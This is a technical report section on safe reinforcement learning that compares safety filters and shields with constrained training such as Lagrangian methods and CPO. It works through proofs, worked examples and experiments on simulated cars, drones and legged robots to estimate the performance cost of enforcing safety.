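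### The theorem

Oh and colleagues cite the papers by Gros and Anderson as examples of a "common misconception" that their own theorem is meant to correct. The theorem starts from a *failure set*, the states that must never occur. In their car simulations, this set includes every state in which the car is less than 2 centimetres from a wall.

Oh and colleagues write $\Omega^*$ for the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. The system cannot be guaranteed to stay safe from any state outside $\Omega^*$. If it could, we could add that state to $\Omega^*$, along with every state its safe policy might visit, and get a larger such set, which contradicts the definition. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$.

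A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and changes nothing else. The replacement can be any safe action.

In the *filtered environment*, this filter is part of the world. When the agent proposes an action $a$ in state $s$, $\phi(s,a)$ is executed, and the agent receives the reward for the executed action. The learning algorithm can treat this as an ordinary environment in which some actions have unexpected effects.

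The proof compares the best return in the filtered environment, $V_\phi$, with the return of the best safe policy, $V_{\text{safe}}$. Each satisfies an equation that adds the next reward to the discounted value of the state $s'$ that follows:

$$V_\phi(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\phi(s')\big] \Big\}$$

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s')\big] \Big\}$$

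In the first equation, the agent may propose any action, but the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ is always safe. The agent can execute any safe action by proposing it. The two maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, and the equations are identical. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the equation has only one bounded solution, so $V_\phi = V_{\text{safe}}$.

After training, the policy runs through the same filter, so it behaves as it did in the filtered environment. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in that environment is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return.

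The agent needs no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it. But the guarantee holds only if the filter runs during training, not if it is added afterwards. So the theorem doesn't contradict Gros and colleagues, whose loss arises when training ignores the filter. It also doesn't contradict Anderson and colleagues, because their fixed shields were more restrictive than a perfect filter.

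The theorem also allows some chattering. An optimal policy will avoid oscillation that slows the robot down and lowers its return, but it may chatter indefinitely if the only effect is motor wear and the reward doesn't penalize wear.

### An example with three routes

Suppose a robot can reach a customer by an unsafe shortcut worth 10, a safe narrow lane worth 8 or a safe wide road worth 5. The safety constraint lowers the best achievable value by 2, from 10 for the shortcut to 8 for the narrow lane, and the theorem does nothing to reduce that loss.

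| Set-up | Route taken | Return | Enforcement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter, policy retrained with it | Narrow lane | 8 | 0 |
| Overcautious filter that also blocks the narrow lane | Wide road | 5 | 3 |
| Perfect filter with the wide road as fallback, policy still proposes the shortcut | Wide road | 5 | 3 |

When the perfect filter is in place during training, the agent earns 8 for proposing the narrow lane but only the value of the fallback for proposing the shortcut, so it learns to propose the narrow lane.

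With the overcautious filter, every proposal ends on the wide road, so training can't help. The proof above still applies in a weaker form, since a fully trained agent achieves the best return possible with the actions its filter allows. Excess caution therefore lowers performance only when it blocks an action the best safe policy would take. A filter that wrongly blocked the wide road instead would not lower performance here.

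In the last row the filter makes no mistakes about safety, but its replacement action is poor and the policy has never adapted to it. Either retraining the policy or making the narrow lane the fallback would recover the three points. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that filters usually choose the smallest correction to the current action, regardless of long-run return, so an existing policy can be suboptimal once filtered. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes a filter that uses a learned estimate of the long-run cost of intervening. The filter's total cost over a run exceeds the lowest possible by at most twice the largest error in that estimate, plus the tolerances allowed at each step.

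There is also a general limit on the loss when a filter is added to an existing policy. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) derives it from the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\phi) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $\delta$ is the largest divergence in any state between the filtered and unfiltered choice of action. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $A_{\max} = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 140, although rewards between 0 and 1 can total at most 100. It does not apply to the last row of the table, where the divergence is infinite because the filter makes the robot take a road that the policy would never have proposed.

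### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the designers have a perfect filter. Standard numerical methods can compute $\Omega^*$ for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. The car simulations have at least 40, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the filter, and neither of their two versions is perfect. One version used the network's safety estimate directly and let some violations through. The other simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following a fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and it approved the action only if the car could come to a stop. This version prevented every violation, but it can reject a safe action if the fallback policy fails to find the safe continuation in time.

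Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a learned filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints, but they say its guarantee does not cover the controller they deploy. In a simulated task where the robot had to walk without touching a protected area, the filtered robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The missing 3% may come from the safety constraint itself, from how the filter enforces it, or from both, because nobody knows the best safe return for this task.

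Training must also start inside $\Omega^*$. From anywhere else, no policy can rule out failure, and a filter may have no safe action left. A hard enough push can move a robot outside $\Omega^*$ even if it started inside. The filter of Zhang and colleagues then picks the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. When they pushed the humanoid hard near a person, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

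The theorem also assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same. Rain lengthens a robot's braking distance, which shrinks $\Omega^*$, so a filter computed for dry roads would approve some unsafe actions. Updating the filter during training, as Anderson and colleagues do, also changes the environment the agent learns in.

The guarantee is harder to extend to settings with other agents that learn or adapt. Wu and colleagues point out that it does not carry over directly to competitive games, where a player's safety and success both depend on the opponent's strategy. They prove a version for two players who each have a perfect filter, one that keeps its player safe whatever the opponent does. If neither player can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. As before, this holds because a perfect filter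 lets through any safe alternative a player might want to try. The result does not cover an opponent who is willing to play unsafely.

Finally, learning has to converge on a nearly optimal policy. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, provided that conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold there. Convergence has been proved for small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for each state and action, but large neural networks often have no such guarantee. The theorem also covers only the eventual result and doesn't bound how long training takes.

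Filtering can itself make convergence harder. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a problem they call action aliasing. A filter that picks the closest safe action maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. An agent that improves its policy through small adjustments gets no signal to move back towards the safe actions. In a simulated drone example, the policy's proposals never reached the safe set, and the filtered action was not the best safe one either. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the designers treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, but add that algorithms rarely find optimal policies in continuous problems. In the route example, an agent that starts with the shortcut might try many slight variations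 of it, earn 5 each time and never discover the narrow lane.

### Budgets instead of bans

The theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns absolute bans. If the rule instead limits average harm, the best permitted policy may take some unsafe actions that a perfect filter would block. Suppose the shortcut carries the same 2% collision risk as the school yard, with the same budget of one collision per hundred trips. A policy that takes the shortcut on half of its trips and the narrow lane on the rest uses the whole budget and returns 9 on average. A perfect filter still returns 8, so its enforcement cost relative to that policy is 1.

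*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield that keeps an agent within a budget for expected harm. ProSh adds the remaining budget to the state, so the agent can take it into account when choosing actions. The agent proposes a probability for each action and gives each action a share of the budget. A network called the backup critic estimates the least future harm possible after each action, and the shield raises any share that is below this estimate. If the average share then exceeds the remaining budget, the shield shifts probability toward the action with the least estimated harm.

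Without discounting, the probability of this backup action is

$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q}$$

where $t$ is the average share after any increases, $x$ is the remaining budget and $q$ is the estimated cost of the backup action. If the policy always proposes the shortcut, then $\lambda = (0.02 - 0.01)/(0.02 - 0) = 0.5$, so the robot takes the backup route on half its trips. With the wide road as backup, its average return is 7.5. A policy that has learned to propose an equal mix of the shortcut and the narrow lane stays within the budget, so the shield leaves it alone and it earns 9.

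The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the backup critic. Let $\Delta_b$ be the critic's largest error for any state and action, and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. The expected cost is then at most the starting budget plus $2\Delta_b/(1-\gamma_c)$. The experiments used $\gamma_c = 0.995$, so the extra term is 400 times the error. With an error of 0.01, the expected cost could exceed the budget by up to 4, and the budget was 10 in most of the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller budget to leave room for such errors.

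The ProSh researchers' result on performance is narrower than that of Oh and colleagues. They prove that some shielded policy comes arbitrarily close to the best return within the budget as the critic's error approaches zero, but only for deterministic environments, where an action always has the same outcome in a given state. When outcomes are random, ProSh gives each possible next state its estimated minimum cost plus the same amount of spare budget. The best policy might instead save the spare budget for the outcomes in which taking a risk would raise the return most. They suggest future versions could learn where risk is most worthwhile.

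The proof also shows only that a good shielded policy exists, and training may not find it. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot had to hop quickly without exceeding a speed limit, both ProSh and PPO-Saute stayed within their budget throughout training, but PPO-Saute, a constrained-training method that also tracks the remaining budget, earned a higher reward.

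## In reinforcement learning, does a filter cost more than constrained training?

In the few experiments that compare them directly, a filter usually reduces return no more than constrained training does, and it prevents many of the violations that occur while an agent learns. The clearest exceptions are filters that overestimate risk. Most of these experiments don't count the substantial work of building or training the filter.

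### How constrained training works

The Lagrangian method keeps the average safety cost $J_c(\pi)$ within the budget $B$ by putting a price $\lambda$ on it, so that the agent can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - B\big)$$

After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - B)\big)$$

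The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below.

For the delivery robot, the school yard yields 4.16 more reward than the detour but carries a 2% risk of a collision. If λ is the penalty per collision, the yard is worth taking as long as 0.02λ is less than 4.16, which means λ is below 208. If the penalty starts at zero, the robot takes the yard on every trip and exceeds its budget of one collision per hundred deliveries, so the penalty rises. Once it passes 208, the robot switches to the detour, its collision risk drops to zero, and the penalty starts to fall. The penalty then swings around 208, and the robot takes the yard about half the time. That average is the best policy within the budget, but at any one moment the robot may be well over budget or needlessly careful.

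Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no price to adjust. It uses recent experience to estimate how a small change in the policy's weights $\theta$ would affect both return and safety cost, then solves a small optimisation problem at every update:

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le B, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

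Here $\theta_k$ are the current weights, and $g$ and $b$ are the estimated slopes of return and safety cost. The last condition keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's, and $H$ measures how quickly behaviour changes with the weights. If the current policy is so far over budget that no permitted step would bring it back within budget, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the safety cost.

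The slopes are accurate only for small changes, so an update can overshoot the budget. Achiam and colleagues proved that the excess is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected long-run cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$, which is too loose to show that a particular robot will stay close to its budget.

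### Violations during training

With both methods, the agent normally has to break the safety rule to learn it. The Lagrange multiplier doesn't rise until the agent has exceeded the safety limit, and CPO cannot estimate what raises the risk of a collision without data that include collisions. Krasowski and colleagues note that such methods can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, although they usually converge to a safer policy.

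Suppose the designers update the robot's collision penalty after every 100 deliveries, with a step size of 1,000. A hundred trips through the yard cause two collisions on average, which is 0.01 per delivery over budget, so each update adds 10 to the penalty. The penalty passes 208 after 21 updates. By then the robot has made 2,100 deliveries and caused about 42 collisions, twice as many as the budget allows. A larger step would shorten this phase but make the later swings wider. Starting with a high penalty wouldn't help either, because an untrained robot hasn't learned which route is dangerous.

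How much this adds to the alignment tax depends on where training happens. In a simulator, 42 collisions use up some computing time, but in a real school yard they would outweigh any plausible difference in return. A fair comparison therefore has to report violations during training as well as the finished policy's performance.

### A direct comparison on two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues ran such a comparison in October 2025 to test their theorem that a perfect filter has no enforcement cost. They simulated a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle inside a square wall, but driving faster is also riskier.

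Three of the four methods trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. One added the *value filter*, which relies on a network's safety estimate, and another added the *rollout filter*, which simulates ahead to check that the car can still stop. The third had no filter, but each episode ended at the first violation. The fourth method was CPO. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

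| Method | Violations during training | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | Level with the others | Highest |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO | Level with the others | Level with plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Level with the others | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower at 100,000 steps, level once converged | Very little at 150,000 steps, level with plain SAC once converged |

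On Circle, the rollout filter also made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to go fast keeps hitting the wall, and that the filter replaces this wasted experience with useful driving. On Goal, where the shortest path is often clear, the filter made less difference to learning speed.

According to the theorem, a filtered policy can at most match the best safe policy. The filtered policy's higher return on Circle therefore means that the other methods had not found the best safe policy. This result is evidence more about how easily the methods learn than about any limit on what constrained training can achieve.

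Some details of the set-up favoured the filters. Their networks were trained separately for two million steps, which is 20 times the training budget on Goal and 13 times the budget on Circle, and the violation counts exclude those steps. One filter can serve any number of tasks with the same surroundings and safety rule, but it would take 20 tasks to bring its training down to 100,000 steps per task.

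CPO also had a smaller network, with 64 units per layer against 256 for SAC. It learns more slowly because it collects fresh experience for each update, whereas SAC stores and reuses past experience. This difference is unrelated to safety, and plain SAC also converged within the step limit, so CPO's slow start is weak evidence of how much constraints hurt performance. The fairest comparison uses CPO's results at convergence, where it tied with the rollout filter on Goal and did worse on Circle.

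### Replacement, projection and masking

How much a filter reduces performance also depends on how it changes an unsafe action. Suppose a robot can steer between −30° and +30°, only angles between −10° and +10° are currently safe, and the policy proposes +24°.

Action replacement could give the robot any angle in the safe range, and action projection would give it +10°. When there are only a few possible actions, action masking removes the unsafe ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a form of masking that shrinks the whole range to fit inside the safe one, which turns +24° into +8°. It also turns a harmless +6° into +2°, whereas replacement and projection would leave +6° unchanged.

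In a benchmark first released in 2022 and published in 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three on balancing a pendulum and on keeping a simulated four-rotor drone hovering in place. They used four learning algorithms, one of them in two versions, with ten random seeds for each. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, not constrained training. On the pendulum, most combinations ended with almost the same reward with or without a filter.

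The quadrotor produced larger differences. The table gives the average reward of the finished policies, where values closer to zero are better. The brackets show the violation rate for unfiltered policies and the intervention rate per step for filtered ones.

| Learning algorithm | No filter | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (94%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
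| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 (0%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 (95%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 (96%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Three of these four unfiltered policies were the least safe and the worst at the task, so by the usual before-and-after measure the filter had a negative tax. This is partly because a drone that hovers where it should also stays inside the safe region, so safety and reward hardly conflict and the constraint reduces reward by almost nothing. PPO with discrete actions learned to hover without any filter, broke no rules and scored −0.11, about the same as with replacement.

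Replacement did best on average across the algorithms. Masking was inconsistent, scoring −0.16 with TD3 but −0.43 with continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designers already have the equations for it. Projection moves the drone to the edge of what is safe, which leaves it fewer safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem with no solution.

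Subtracting a constant from the reward whenever the filter intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average over the five set-ups, but the effect varied by set-up. For discrete PPO with projection, this penalty improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2%. With random replacement, it changed neither figure for SAC and slightly lowered the reward for TD3, from −0.19 to −0.21.

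Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower intervention rate often goes with a higher reward. With TD3, however, replacing unsafe actions with those of a failsafe controller intervened on 5% of steps and scored −0.26, while projection intervened on 26% and scored −0.25.

### Adding a shield to a constrained policy

More recent work tends to combine the two approaches. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) starts from RCPO, a constrained-training method that subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward. It adds a training term that steers the policy away from costly actions, and a shield that operates while the robot runs.

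The shield acts only when the robot is near a hazard. It draws several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and subtracts a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate. It then picks at random from the safest candidates that pass, or takes the least unsafe one if none pass. The robot's mass, friction and other physical properties change between episodes, and the shield infers them from recent movements.

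Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run violation rate is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the share of predictions that miss by more than the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ reflects how often the shield cannot find a safe action. They set $\delta$ to 2%. If $\bar\epsilon$ were 5%, the bound would be 6.9%, but nobody knows $\bar\epsilon$ in advance.

The experiments compared the approach with six baselines, using two robots on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds and two million steps each. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrangian penalty for violations to PPO, tended to earn high returns but with more violations. CPO kept violations low but often gave up return. RCPO combined with the extra training term and the shield had fewer violations than the baselines and competitive returns, and adding only the shield to RCPO achieved part of this improvement. The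 baselines had an advantage, though, because they received the true physical properties as an input.

Training every method with a safety budget of zero put constrained training at a disadvantage, because its strength is that it can make good use of a budget. With a budget of zero, the Lagrangian update also can never lower the penalty weight, since no policy can have a safety cost below zero. A run of early accidents therefore raises the penalty weight permanently.

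Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute with the shield, depending on the robot and task. Its designers also collected a million steps of driving beforehand to train the part that predicts movement. They report that the shield was triggered on 7% to 29% of steps, but this counts every time the robot came close enough to a hazard for a full check, so it doesn't show how often the shield changed what the robot did.

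*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets above zero and reports actual returns. It starts with SCARED, a policy trained with a Lagrangian method. The policy adapts to new tasks by taking its earlier attempts as input, without changing its parameters. The Q-Barrier shield then estimates the future safety cost of each candidate action and compares it with the remaining budget. Actions within the budget keep their full weight. If an action would exceed the budget by $x$, the shield multiplies its weight by $e^{-x}$, so an excess of 1 leaves 37% of the weight and an excess of 3 leaves 5%.

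The table shows averages over 100 test tasks in three of the five environments. In DarkRoom, the agent has to navigate without seeing the goal or the obstacles. In the other two, a simulated animal has to run at a set speed.

| Environment | Return, SCARED alone | Return, with shield | Safety cost, SCARED alone | Safety cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
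| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the first two environments, the shield improved both return and safety, so the constrained policy was noticeably worse than the best one available. In the two environments not shown, a point robot and a car, the shield gave higher returns early on. Its safety costs were higher for the first few attempts and lower after that.

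Constrained training had its best result in these experiments on HalfCheetah. The shield reduced return by 39% there, and most of the harm it prevented was within the budget. The budgets ranged evenly from 0 to 5, averaging 2.5, and SCARED alone was already below that average at 1.84. The shield's predictions were least accurate in this environment, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that this made it overcautious. In this report's terms, most of the lost return looks like enforcement cost.

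Constrained training also did well in the hopping-robot task described earlier, where PPO-Saute earned more reward than the ProSh shield while both kept to the same budget.

### Shields that have to learn their model

Many shields need a model of the environment before training starts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that learns part of this model during training. The agent knows which situations can follow each action but not how likely each is. It estimates these probabilities as it explores and uses them to compute a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

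In their "gravity" task, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. They repeated each set-up 100 times:

| Set-up | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield computed from learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield with the true model loses 10.49 points, much of which is probably unavoidable if the agent is to stay out of the well. The learned shield loses another 11.59 for nearly the same level of safety. This additional loss comes from enforcing safety without knowing the model, and it is larger than the loss from safety itself. Some of it was avoidable, since updating the shield every 1,500 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the return to 11.02 and lowered the share of unsafe episodes to 3.5%.

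The result also depends heavily on how many steps ahead the shield looks. In the gravity task, a 6-step lookahead gave a return of 24.61, and 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. With 200 steps, the return fell to 1.24 and the unsafe share to 1.5%. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. With a 100-step lookahead, the shield blocked that road and no episodes ended badly.

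A shield without a model shares the main weakness of constrained training, because it has to take risks to learn. It cannot distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, and in early tests it blocked large parts of the environment that were safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action 5% of the time, including actions the shield would have blocked. They did not compare their method with constrained training.

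### The case for constrained training

Building a model of the environment is often the biggest obstacle to using a shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that shields are rarely used in reinforcement learning even though the theory is well developed. Designers have to describe the environment in a formal modelling language that many practitioners don't know, and leave out enough irrelevant detail to keep the calculation manageable. They also have to write a function that translates what the robot senses into a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer's software automates much of the rest, but it generates the model automatically only for a family of simple grid worlds.

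Constrained training needs none of this. Designers only have to supply a signal that indicates when harm happens. Krasowski and colleagues consider this the main advantage of such methods, and see high potential for using them where unsafe actions do little damage. Constrained training also doesn't need a safe fallback, which matters for systems that have no safe way to stop. After training, the policy runs without the delay of checking each action or the risk that the checker fails.

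The drawback of constrained training is that nothing stops the policy from acting unsafely if conditions change. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues cite earlier work on diabetes control in which policies that had met their safety constraints in training violated them on new simulated patients. A filter can also fail in new conditions if its model no longer fits them, but its designers can update it without retraining the policy.

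### What small simulated tasks cannot show

The rollout filter of Oh and colleagues had no violations partly because a car that has stopped in an empty arena is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. In such settings, designers have to find another safe state to end in, and the filter may have to intervene much earlier to reach it. The pillars and walls in the Goal task also never moved.

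The filter's forecasts also came from a simulator, so the experiment doesn't test how well the filter works when its forecasts are wrong about the real world. Krasowski and colleagues think their results are likely to transfer, because engineers often reduce a complex machine to a simple model with added disturbance. But in their survey, which identified 47 papers on provably safe methods, they found few real-world applications and little work on complex systems with many variables.

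A perfect record in these tests doesn't rule out rare violations. Five runs of 100,000 steps without a violation total 500,000 steps. If we treat the steps as independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as 6 per million at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would commit a violation about every four and a half hours. Stronger assurance requires either a proof that the filter works, which depends on the model being right, or far more testing than any of these experiments included.

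## What changes when a policy is trained with its filter in place?

A policy trained with its filter on usually loses less performance to the filter than one trained without it, but it may fail badly if someone later switches the filter off. Oh and colleagues prove that filtering causes no performance loss, but their theorem requires the same perfect filter in training and in use. Experiments with a small drone show how much of the benefit remains with an imperfect filter and an ordinary learning algorithm.

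### The drone and its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, worked with the Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. In their simulated task, the drone has five seconds to fly a figure-eight, and the policy sets the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second. The reward at each step is $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the drone and the point where it should be. Perfect tracking earns 1 per step, so the maximum return is 250.

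The safety rules limit the drone's speed, tilt, rotation and position. The position limits are 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so a safe drone has to cut off the outermost parts of the course and lose some return.

The filter is a *model predictive safety filter*. At every step it uses a model of the drone to plan the next $H = 20$ steps, or 0.4 seconds of flight. In simplified form, it solves

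$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0,\dots,x_{H-1} \in X_{\text{safe}}, \quad x_H \in X_{\text{end}}$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy proposes, $u_0$ is the action the drone carries out, and $x_0, \dots, x_H$ are the predicted states. $X_{\text{end}}$ is a set of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. The full version requires the plan to stay safe for every modelling error up to a measured limit. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter does not change it. Otherwise the drone carries out the closest action that begins a safe plan, and the filter plans again at the next step.

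Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and made three changes to the usual procedure:

- The filter corrects every action during training. PPO stores the proposed action together with the reward and next state that followed from the corrected one, so the algorithm treats the filter as part of the drone's physics.
- The reward falls by $\alpha\|a - u_0\|^2$, a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.
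- Each training episode starts from a state where the filter can find a safe plan.

Filtering cut violations during training to almost nothing, safe starts made learning faster, and the penalty made the flight smoother. Of all the combinations tested, using all three gave the highest return.

The baseline policies learned without a filter, and some lost $\beta$ points of reward for every step that broke a limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried two methods that build safety into training, CPO and Safe Explorer, but neither converged on this task.

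### How much of the loss training recovers

The table shows averages over five training runs and 100 starting points. The last two columns describe training, and the other figures describe the finished policies.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Steps in violation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
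| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

A policy that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scores 222.1 on its own and 200.2 once the filter is on, a loss of 21.9 points. Training with the filter at α = 1 raises the filtered score to 214.1. The share of the loss recovered is

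$$\frac{214.1 - 200.2}{222.1 - 200.2} = \frac{13.9}{21.9} \approx 63\%$$

The remaining gap is 8.0 points. Some of it is constraint cost, because no safe drone can follow the whole figure-eight, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

The 63% is rough because the returns have standard deviations of 14 to 17 points, although these include differences between starting points as well as between training runs. The figure also depends on the baseline. One policy trained without the filter, with β = 0.01, scored 229.0 on its own, and the remaining gap to that score is 14.9 points.

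Training without the filter can also recover much of the lost score. The policy trained with β = 0.1 scored 210.3 when the filter was added, recovering 10.1 of the 21.9 points, or 46%. But it broke the limits on two-thirds of its training steps, compared with 0.22% when the filter was on during training. The violations with the filter on occurred only because the researchers let it exceed the limits slightly when it could find no fully safe plan.

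Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policies needed only 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200, so the computing time to reach that score roughly doubled. They reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps and about half the computing time. The filter adds proportionally less time when the steps are already slow. In the more detailed simulator that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to prepare for real flights, it lengthened each step by only 14%.

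### Chattering and the real flights

To measure chattering, the study looks at how abruptly the commands change from one step to the next:

$$C = \sqrt{\sum_{k} \left\| \frac{u_k - u_{k-1}}{\delta t} \right\|^2}$$

In this formula $u_k$ is the command that the drone carries out at step $k$, and $\delta t$ is the length of a step. With the filter on, $C$ was 16.4 for the policy that trained without a filter or penalty. Training with the filter reduced it to 7.5 at α = 1 and 3.0 at α = 100. A penalty for violations also reduced it, to 4.7 at β = 0.1 and 3.2 at β = 1. Both kinds of penalty train the policy to stay away from the limits, so the filter has less to correct.

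In the real flights, the drone had 15 seconds to fly a figure-eight twice, with 25 commands a second and a maximum return of 375. Each policy learned in simulation, then flew five times with the filter on. Training with the filter at α = 1 gave a return of 316.1, 20% more than the 263.5 of the policy trained without a filter or penalty. The gain was only 1.4% over a baseline with β = 1, which scored 311.7 and flew more smoothly ($C$ was 143.8, against 199.9). Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the real task was simpler and the baseline cautious. They don't report returns for real flights without the filter, so we cannot calculate the share of the loss recovered.

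### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Penalties were a much weaker substitute in a task with an opponent. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, four-legged robots competed to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained policies with four existing methods, including CPO and a reward penalty, and tested each policy without a filter and with one added after training.

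Adding the filter after training made all four policies safer. For PPO-Lagrangian, the share of games without a violation rose from 69.1% to 91.5%. But no policy's win rate changed by more than 7.4 percentage points, and none of the four won more than 53.5% of its games with the filter. The policy that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four methods, in one case from 68.1% to 46.0%.

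A violation loses the game, so a filter that only prevented violations should have produced more wins. The robots must have lost many of those games in other ways. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, and that the filter's frequent corrections disrupted their play. Win rates depend on the opponents, though, so these results don't give a general figure for the alignment tax.

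### Why a policy comes to depend on its filter

The drone policy trained with the filter at α = 1 scored 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. It did worse without the filter because PPO credits each proposed action with the result of the action the drone carried out, so the policy never learns what its unsafe proposals would have done.

Action aliasing, which Markgraf and colleagues analysed, makes this worse. In the earlier steering example, projection turns both +12° and +24° into +10°, so both earn the same task reward and that reward does not train the policy to favour +12°. If someone removes the filter, the robot steers at whatever angle the policy proposes. It soon reaches situations that never occurred in training, where the policy's proposals are even less reliable.

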